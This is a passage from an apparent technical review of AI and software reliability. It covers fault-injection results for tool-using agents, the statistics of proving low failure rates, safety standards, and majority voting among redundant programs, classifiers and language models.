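The largest difference is how long the faults lasted. In the MCP-Injector mix, 91% of faults were permanent, so a tool that failed once kept failing. Rabanser and colleagues drew a fault afresh at each call, with a probability of 20%. Their published procedure then retried the call up to three times on the agent's behalf, and the retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. An agent that made ten calls per run would see no faults in about four runs out of five. In the MCP-Injector experiment, only 12% of the runs meant to contain faults had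 none.

A permanent fault can also make a task impossible. If a price service never responds, an agent cannot report its live prices and can at best find another source or tell the user. Consistent with this, scores fell by 97% on a task that depended on live data about games but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do alone. The 60% drop therefore overstates how badly the agents handled the faults, because part of it reflects information that no agent could have obtained.

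The two experiments also differed in their scoring and models. Rabanser and colleagues counted each task as a success or a failure and divided accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, so an answer that was less complete but still correct lost nothing. On the other experiment's scale from 0 to 10, such an answer could lose several points. The models Rabanser and colleagues tested included some of the strongest commercial systems of spring 2026, whereas the gpt-oss models are smaller, open-weight, and ran on consumer computers with limited room for long conversations. These two experiments therefore don't show how well a strong model handles a tool that stays broken.

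Neither study included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading public models of November 2026, or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The test measured the quality of the work, but not whether the newest models are more consistent from run to run or better at recognising their own wrong answers.

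## Statistical testing: how low a failure rate can be shown

A model can be accurate enough for its job without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a classifier misreads one road sign in a million. Engineers who test it on 10,000 signs will almost certainly see no mistakes, but they would probably also see none if it misread one in 50,000. Estimating failure rates is part of fault forecasting, and the number of trials limits how low a rate testing can show, however good the model is.

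### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate. A system that fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that this probability is at most some small number δ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, gives

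n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For 95% confidence, δ is 5%, and ln(1/δ) = ln(20) is almost exactly 3. The number of trials needed is therefore about three divided by the failure rate, or 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and three million for a rate of one in a million.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the tested system has a 95% probability of being good enough. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that fails once in 100,000 trials, ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

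Each trial also needs a correct label for comparison. If 3.3% of the labels were wrong, the rate Northcutt and colleagues estimated, a perfect classifier would appear to misread about 100,000 of three million signs, and someone would have to check all of those.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for them. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about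 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock called test-driving on this scale impossible before cars go on sale. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles, so the distance is now achievable, but they drove most of those miles while the company was already carrying passengers.

### After a failure

If testers see k failures, they need enough trials that a system at the limit would have shown k or fewer at most 5% of the time. With λ = np, the number of failures such a system would have on average, the condition is

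e^−λ (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) ≤ 0.05.

| Failures seen | Trials to show 1 in 10,000 | Miles to show the US death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 47,000 | 435 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 578 million |
| 5 | 105,000 | 964 million |
| 10 | 170,000 | 1,556 million |

The first failure raises the requirement by 58%. But testers may use a row of the table only if they chose it in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 trials, see one failure and then carry on to 47,000. A system exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a single hazardous event as failing a test designed for none, and does not allow an extension. If the event was serious enough, the engineers have to change the system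 and begin a new test.

A changed system, such as a retrained model, has its own failure rate, so the evidence for it has to be collected from the beginning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make even ordinary software less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists software updates, perhaps weekly ones, among the things that may invalidate a car's record.

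RAND's hundred cars would cover about 420,000 miles in a week. If their maker updated the software weekly, the miles driven on one version could at best show a death rate below one per 140,000 miles, about 650 times the human rate. Discarding all the miles driven on the previous version is probably too strict when an update is small, but the formula cannot count them in part.

### Ultra-high dependability

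Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

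Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the improvement that debugging brings, using data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first correction to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but the last of these bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

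Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to find the common faults first and the rare ones later.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them fast. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. This exception partly applies to a sign classifier, since a computer can process stored pictures much faster than a car passes signs. But engineers still have to find and label enough different pictures, which is slower.

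Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a long run without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run another million is about one in a thousand. To expect more than this, the observer must have had good reasons for confidence before the test. A developer's record is only a weak reason. If all ten of a firm's earlier products met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12.

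Requiring a failure rate of one in a billion hours is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

### The same limit for redundant parts

Redundancy seems to offer an escape, because engineers can test each part to a modest level and multiply. Butler and Finelli take three programs that vote, each failing once in a million executions. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together. If they fail independently, this has a probability of about

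3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

per execution, or about one in a hundred million per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, Butler and Finelli note, the hourly figure could lie anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

Testing can reveal strong dependence between programs' failures, as several experiments have for separately written programs, but it cannot establish independence when joint failures are this rare. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that joint failures should occur about once in several billion hours if the programs are independent, but they really occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the programs were independent when joint failures were about 300 times as frequent as they had calculated.

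A low failure rate is just as hard to show for a model with a checker. Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 answers and the checker misses one wrong answer in 1,000, for a combined failure rate of one in a million. By the trial-count formula, showing that the checker is this good takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all of them caught. The model must give about three million answers to produce that many wrong ones, which is as many trials as testing the whole system directly would take.

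Engineers can test a check in fewer trials by giving it deliberately wrong answers. They can feed it 3,000 false labels in an afternoon, but then they have to argue that these labels resemble the model's own mistakes. A check may catch every random false label and still miss the errors the model makes when a sign is half covered, especially if the check uses the same image as the model.

So the difficulty of showing very low failure rates is not a reason to prefer fault tolerance to prevention. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers cannot use experiments to choose between fault tolerance and methods such as formal proof for ultra-reliable systems. At more modest reliability levels they can, because they can test the complete system, including its checks, and count how often it fails.

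### Tests that resemble use

All these calculations assume that trials are independent and that inputs arrive in the same proportions as in use. Suppose a classifier misreads one sign in 100,000 on clear days and one in 1,000 in snow. If 1% of the test signs are snowy, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 50,000. In a winter when 20% of signs are snowy, the same model fails about once in 4,800 signs, ten times as often. A larger test with 1% snowy signs would estimate the first rate more precisely, but that rate would still be wrong for the winter.

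The assumption that trials are independent can also fail. Thirty thousand video frames from one street contain far less information than 30,000 signs from different places. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial. They accept that successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

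They also show that a claim an assessor meant to be cautious can turn out dangerously optimistic if the log records only that a safety monitor failed, and not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger.

### Evidence from before the test

One objection to the trial-count formula is that it leaves out everything engineers know before testing starts. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the distribution consistent with them that gives the most pessimistic answer.

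Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to RAND's example. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal ε, here a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one. The claim to be shown is only that the rate is below p, the human rate. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and only just above p otherwise. To reach confidence C after a run without deaths, the car then needs about

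n ≈ ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (p − ε)

miles. With C at 95% and θ at 90%, this is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ at 10% it is 476 million, well above RAND's. The method can therefore be stricter than the classical formula, and it becomes much stricter once people have died. In an example with 43 deaths and a claim 20% better than the human rate, even the confident assessor needs 79 billion miles, against 5 billion by RAND's method.

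The weak point is θ, because being 90% sure that an untested car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a separate safety system that contains no machine learning and has a simple job, such as stopping the car, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. If so, most of the saving in test miles comes from fault tolerance and depends on the strength of the evidence for that safety system. A developer who relied only on the network's accuracy would have less evidence to support θ.

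The method also lets an assessor count some of the earlier evidence after a change. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs another 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version that is probably no worse than the old one.

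*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which winter driving is used as evidence about summer driving. The assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 80% sure for each season that the car fails in at most one traffic situation in 10,000. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 situations in summer, a thousand situations handled without failure in winter can replace about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less support, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer driving is more dangerous.

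### Simulation, targeted sampling and proof

Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues. But a simulator can reveal only failures whose causes its builders included. If a car misreads signs behind a kind of branch that the simulator never draws, another 10 billion simulated miles will not reveal the problem. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of reducing test driving, including simulation. They found substantial shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads, though they acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement.

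Testers can also include difficult cases more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards. If snowy signs make up 1% of signs in use but 50% of the test, each failure on a snowy sign counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of tests needed when the testers know where failures happen. Suppose only half-covered signs cause failures, and they make up one sign in 1,000. An overall rate of one failure in a million then allows one failure per 1,000 half-covered signs. Showing this rate takes 3,000 half-covered signs, instead of three million signs sampled as they occur in use. But this saving assumes that all other signs are safe, and showing that by testing would again take millions of trials.

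Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of 300-neuron networks built to help aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers have since verified image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically only for small changes to particular pictures. Such a proof can show that no slight change in brightness will make the classifier mistake one photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but it does not cover other photographs.

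Larger computers would help with the size of the networks, but deciding what to prove is also a problem. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Engineers can specify collision avoidance in terms of distances and speeds, but nobody has a formal definition of the pictures that show a stop sign behind a branch. Proof is more promising for the simple safety system around the network, which is also where Zhao and colleagues hope to find their prior confidence.

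### Targets in standards and law

Several safety standards set numerical limits. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels for systems that operate continuously, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failures. The table shows how long a test without failures must last to demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence.

| Target | Highest rate per hour | Hours without failure | Time with 1,000 machines running non-stop |
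|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12 days |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| US road deaths, at 25 miles per hour | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million | 15 months |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic failure conditions in airliners | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

A large fleet could reach the first three rows if its software stayed the same, but testing alone cannot reach the last two. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

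The standards mostly do not require such a demonstration for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the airliner figure excludes software faults. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, sets a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour at its strictest level, but only for random hardware failures. These standards mainly prescribe how to develop and check software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

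Its companion ISO 21448 comes closer to requiring a number. A worked example in the standard considers emergency braking systems that brake when nothing is there. It bases the acceptable rate of needless stops on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions, then calculates the required test distance with the same formula as RAND's. Betschinske and colleagues describe how engineers can shorten the test by accounting for needless stops that harm nobody. For example, if one needless stop in ten led to a collision, the acceptable rate of needless stops would be ten times higher and the test distance a tenth as long.

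The European Union's AI Act sets no failure rate. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, is one way the article lists to achieve this. Because resilience is a separate requirement, a provider cannot meet it merely by reporting high accuracy.

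Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Cars and aircraft fall under their own approval laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

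## Experiments on redundancy: several models voting on one answer

A car could carry three sign classifiers and act on the label that at least two of them give. This vote masks a wrong answer from one classifier, even if nobody knows which one was wrong. How much it helps depends on how often the classifiers are wrong on the same sign. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test can establish that redundant parts fail independently at the very low failure rates that aircraft need. At ordinary error rates, though, experimenters can count the joint failures, and they have done so since the 1980s, first with programs that people wrote separately and later with learned models.

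### What a vote can gain

Suppose three classifiers each misread 5% of signs, independently of one another. The vote fails when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. Voting has cut the error rate to a seventh without improving any of the classifiers.

Now suppose that branches cover 2% of the signs so badly that all three classifiers misread them. Each classifier still misreads 5% of all signs, so on the other 98% it is wrong about 3.06% of the time, independently of the others. The vote then fails with probability

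0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.0306² − 2 × 0.0306³) ≈ 0.023.

The error rate is now 2.3%, and nearly 90% of the errors come from the covered signs. Adding classifiers hardly helps, because if they all misread the same 2% of signs, the error rate cannot fall below 2% however many vote. With five independent classifiers, the vote would fail on about 0.1% of signs.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

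By the mid-1980s several safety systems relied on separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe these systems and test the assumption behind them, that programs developed independently also fail independently.

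Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could use any reference books but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and they then ran it on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

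Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. Their use of students and a single specification is a fair objection, but the students' programs were highly reliable, and Knight and Leveson also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of them.

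The experiment refuted the assumption that versions fail independently, but it did not show that voting is useless. A three-version system can fail much more often than independence would predict and still fail much less often than a single program.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation for joint failures that does not require contact between the programmers. Of all the programs that competent people might write for a specification, a share θ(x) fails on input x. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the central idea is that θ(x) varies between inputs because some are harder to process correctly.

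If two programs are drawn at random from this population, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. So two programs can be independent in every way their developers control and still fail together more often than the first term alone would imply.

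With three versions, voting changes the probability of failure on input x from θ to 3θ² − 2θ³. This is lower than θ when θ is below one half and higher when θ is above it. In every row of the table, a single version fails on 5% of all inputs, and all of its failures are on the hard inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Failure rate of a three-version vote |
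|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 6.25% | 80% | 5.6% |

Voting doesn't help in the third row and makes the results worse in the last, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee also give a general condition under which using several versions is better than using one.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

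E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Designers who want redundancy should therefore look for methods for which different inputs are hard. Using separate teams does not guarantee this on its own.

### The same task given to coding agents

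Producing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as producing one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that this cost was a major obstacle to the method, and that language models now make programs cheap enough to experiment with many versions.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents. They combined five agent programs, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each wrote one version. Forty-eight versions passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

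Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle whose diameter joins the outer two contains all three. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

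Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three versions and counted a group as failing whenever at least two members failed. On average, single versions failed 387 times and groups of three failed 131 times. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One version failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the average would be about 173 failures per version. Voting is good at masking one bad version, but a longer acceptance test is also good at catching one. A program that fails on about 1% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. Voting was less effective against the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs on which the shared mistake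 typically caused a failure. About 7,200 random tests would have had a 95% chance of exposing that mistake in any version that contained it.

This supports fault removal when engineers have a trusted reference to test against, as these researchers did. Voting is more valuable without one, because it needs only the versions themselves.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers first removed solutions that failed basic tests. Among the rest, 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for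 a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Both gains were less than half of what independent failures would have given.

Changing the prompt had almost no effect on joint failures, and changing the programming language had only a small one. Changing the model helped more. Groups of three solutions from one model achieved 27% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. But the single-model groups were still slightly more reliable, at 0.92 against 0.90, probably because strong models had more solutions left after the filtering. A group of similar but accurate solutions can be more reliable than a more varied group of weaker ones.

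### Classifiers that outvote the best one

Learned models can differ in their training data, their architecture or the method that produced them. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), Machida trained three kinds of classifier to read handwritten digits: a convolutional neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary. On 10,000 test digits, they made 109, 293 and 296 mistakes respectively.

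If the three models failed independently, a vote among them would be 99.85% accurate. Machida's estimate, based on the actual overlap of their mistakes, was 98.07%. The neural network alone was right 98.91% of the time, so voting was less accurate than the best single model.

Machida derived a condition that explains this. A vote changes the outcome for the best model only when the other two outvote it. It gains on inputs that the best model alone gets wrong and loses on inputs that the best model alone gets right. With three versions, voting is therefore an improvement only if

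A majority vote among three models is more accurate than the best model alone when the inputs on which only the best model is wrong outnumber the inputs on which the best model is right and both of the others are wrong.

Machida's counts imply that the vote would correct 20 of the neural network's mistakes and add 104 new ones, leaving 193 in total. This assumes that any input on which two models are wrong counts as a failure, even if their wrong answers differ.

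The condition can fail even when the models are similar in quality. Machida also trained three neural networks of different designs, which made 89, 109 and 155 mistakes. By the same calculation, voting would produce 90 mistakes, one more than the best network alone.

A model with lower overall accuracy can still be the best on the inputs that matter most. In a second experiment, with Belgian traffic signs, the simplest of the three networks made the most mistakes overall but classified all 45 stop signs correctly. The other two networks misclassified the same two stop signs, so a majority vote would have misclassified them as well. Two signs are too few for a general conclusion, but they show how a plain vote can discard a correct minority answer. A weighted vote could give the simplest network more influence on stop signs, if engineers knew beforehand that it was better at classifying them.

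Redundancy works much better when the fault affects only one model at a time. In slides from a talk, Machida (2025) describes driving simulations with three object detectors whose weights the researchers had randomly corrupted, as hardware faults might. Such corruption affects each detector separately, whereas a branch in front of a sign can affect all three at once. The system tolerated one corrupted detector, but safety was not guaranteed with more. When the researchers periodically replaced the detectors with uncorrupted copies, the car had no collisions on any of the tested routes.

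### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. According to Chen's summary in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the models' mistakes overlapped substantially, and more so if the models came from the same provider or were more accurate. The link with accuracy makes it harder to combine prevention and tolerance, because the errors that remain in better models are also harder for other good models to catch.

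Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no judgements from 28 models. The models had to check claims against evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai describe shared errors with a simple statistical model, in which each answer depends partly on a factor that all the models share, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly on one of its own. Let p be each model's accuracy, ρ the correlation that the shared factor produces, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As the number of voters grows without limit, the error rate of the majority approaches

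Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

Even with an unlimited number of models, the majority's error rate stays above zero whenever ρ is above zero. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. At that value, an unlimited number of models that are each wrong 20% of the time would still give a wrong majority 14% of the time. If each were wrong 5% of the time, the majority would be wrong 1.7% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same limit for the best possible way of combining such answers, so a better voting rule would not remove it.

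Asking the same model again gave almost no new information in these tasks. The median correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three repeated answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, this happens with probability

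p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. If each model were wrong on 10% of false claims, the same drop in correlation would lower the joint rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 2.0%. In this example, preventing errors in each model reduces joint errors more than making the models less alike.

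Designers can get somewhat better results from voting by measuring the models' diversity instead of assuming it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. They picked groups of five models whose texts differed most by this measure. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than other groups of similar ability.

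### The questions that every model gets wrong

If all the models in a group are wrong on a question, no method that picks one of their answers can be right. Let β be the share of such questions. The accuracy of any vote, or of a router that sends each question to one model, is then at most

1 − β.

Chen measured β, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and choosing among their answers could give at most 94.8% accuracy. The best single model scored 83.6%. The usual statistical model of shared errors, fitted to pairs of models, predicted a β of only about 2%.

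The ceiling is estimated from very few questions. With 17 events, the 95% confidence interval for β is 3.0% to 8.1%. For a set of 63 programming problems that 18 models tried, the estimate is based on 5 problems, and the interval is 2.6% to 17.6%. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate β.

Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer without the options. Chen gave the models 79 science questions with answer options, and each question was answered correctly by at least one model. After he removed the options, there were ten questions that no model got right. With dozens of models and a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right option by chance. This raises the share of questions that some model gets right, but it doesn't help anyone tell which model to trust.

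Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine β. The table shows why with a small example, in which three models answer four questions in each of two groups.

| Question | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Models 2 and 3 | Model 2 |
| 4 | None | Model 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. But β is zero in group A and 25% in group B. Group A therefore has the higher ceiling, yet a majority vote gets three of the four questions wrong there and only one wrong in group B. A majority vote may thus fail to achieve the improvement that a low β makes possible.

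Routers also have trouble achieving the possible gain over the best single model. Chen trained a router to predict which of 15 models to ask on a mixed set of questions, and it achieved about 9% of that gain, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A language model given the same job sent every question to the best single model.

The limit does not apply to a system that can construct a new answer from parts of several wrong ones. For any other system, the limit rises only if someone adds a model that can correctly answer a question all the other models get wrong.

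### Several versions or one good one

Three voting versions cost more than one, so a fair comparison gives the single version the whole budget. Les Hatton's 1997 article, *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, concluded from data on existing systems that diverse versions running in parallel were significantly more reliable than the best single program that current methods could produce, and that they were cost-effective in the long run where failures are expensive. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. Taking limited development time into account, Sha found that it is almost always better to put all the effort into one reliable version than to divide it among three.

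Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) note in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that the known experiments confirm that diverse software is more reliable "on average" than a single version. But a larger budget might produce a single version that is better than average. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 11 accepted versions from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, passed all one million tests. A developer who had known to choose Codex would not have needed a vote, but voting could have protected a developer who didn't know this from the effects of a bad choice.

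The disagreement is about how much reliability the extra money buys and how many mistakes the versions share. For a learned model, one can estimate the break-even point. Suppose a firm can label enough pictures for one large training set or three separate sets a third of the size. If a model trained on a third of the pictures is wrong 5% of the time, and error falls as a power of the training-set size with an exponent of 0.35, the steep end of the range that Hestness and colleagues measured, then a model trained on all the pictures would be wrong 3.4% of the time. Suppose some mistakes are common to all three smaller models and the rest are independent. Their vote is then more accurate than the large model as long as they share less than about two thirds of their mistakes. The firm could instead train all three on all the pictures, which would make each more accurate but probably make their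 mistakes more alike.

Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 language models and compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote with that of its best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. This happened because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, as Machida also found with digits.

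The result changed when Chen used only models of similar accuracy and compared a vote of three different models with three answers from the best one. The mixed vote was more accurate by an average of 2.7 points, and it was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On a set of mathematics problems, where the models' mistakes were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Voting across different models can therefore add a little accuracy when they are about equally good, but when one is clearly better, the vote tends to do worse than that model alone.

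### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive result for voting comes from a task unusually well suited to it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly.

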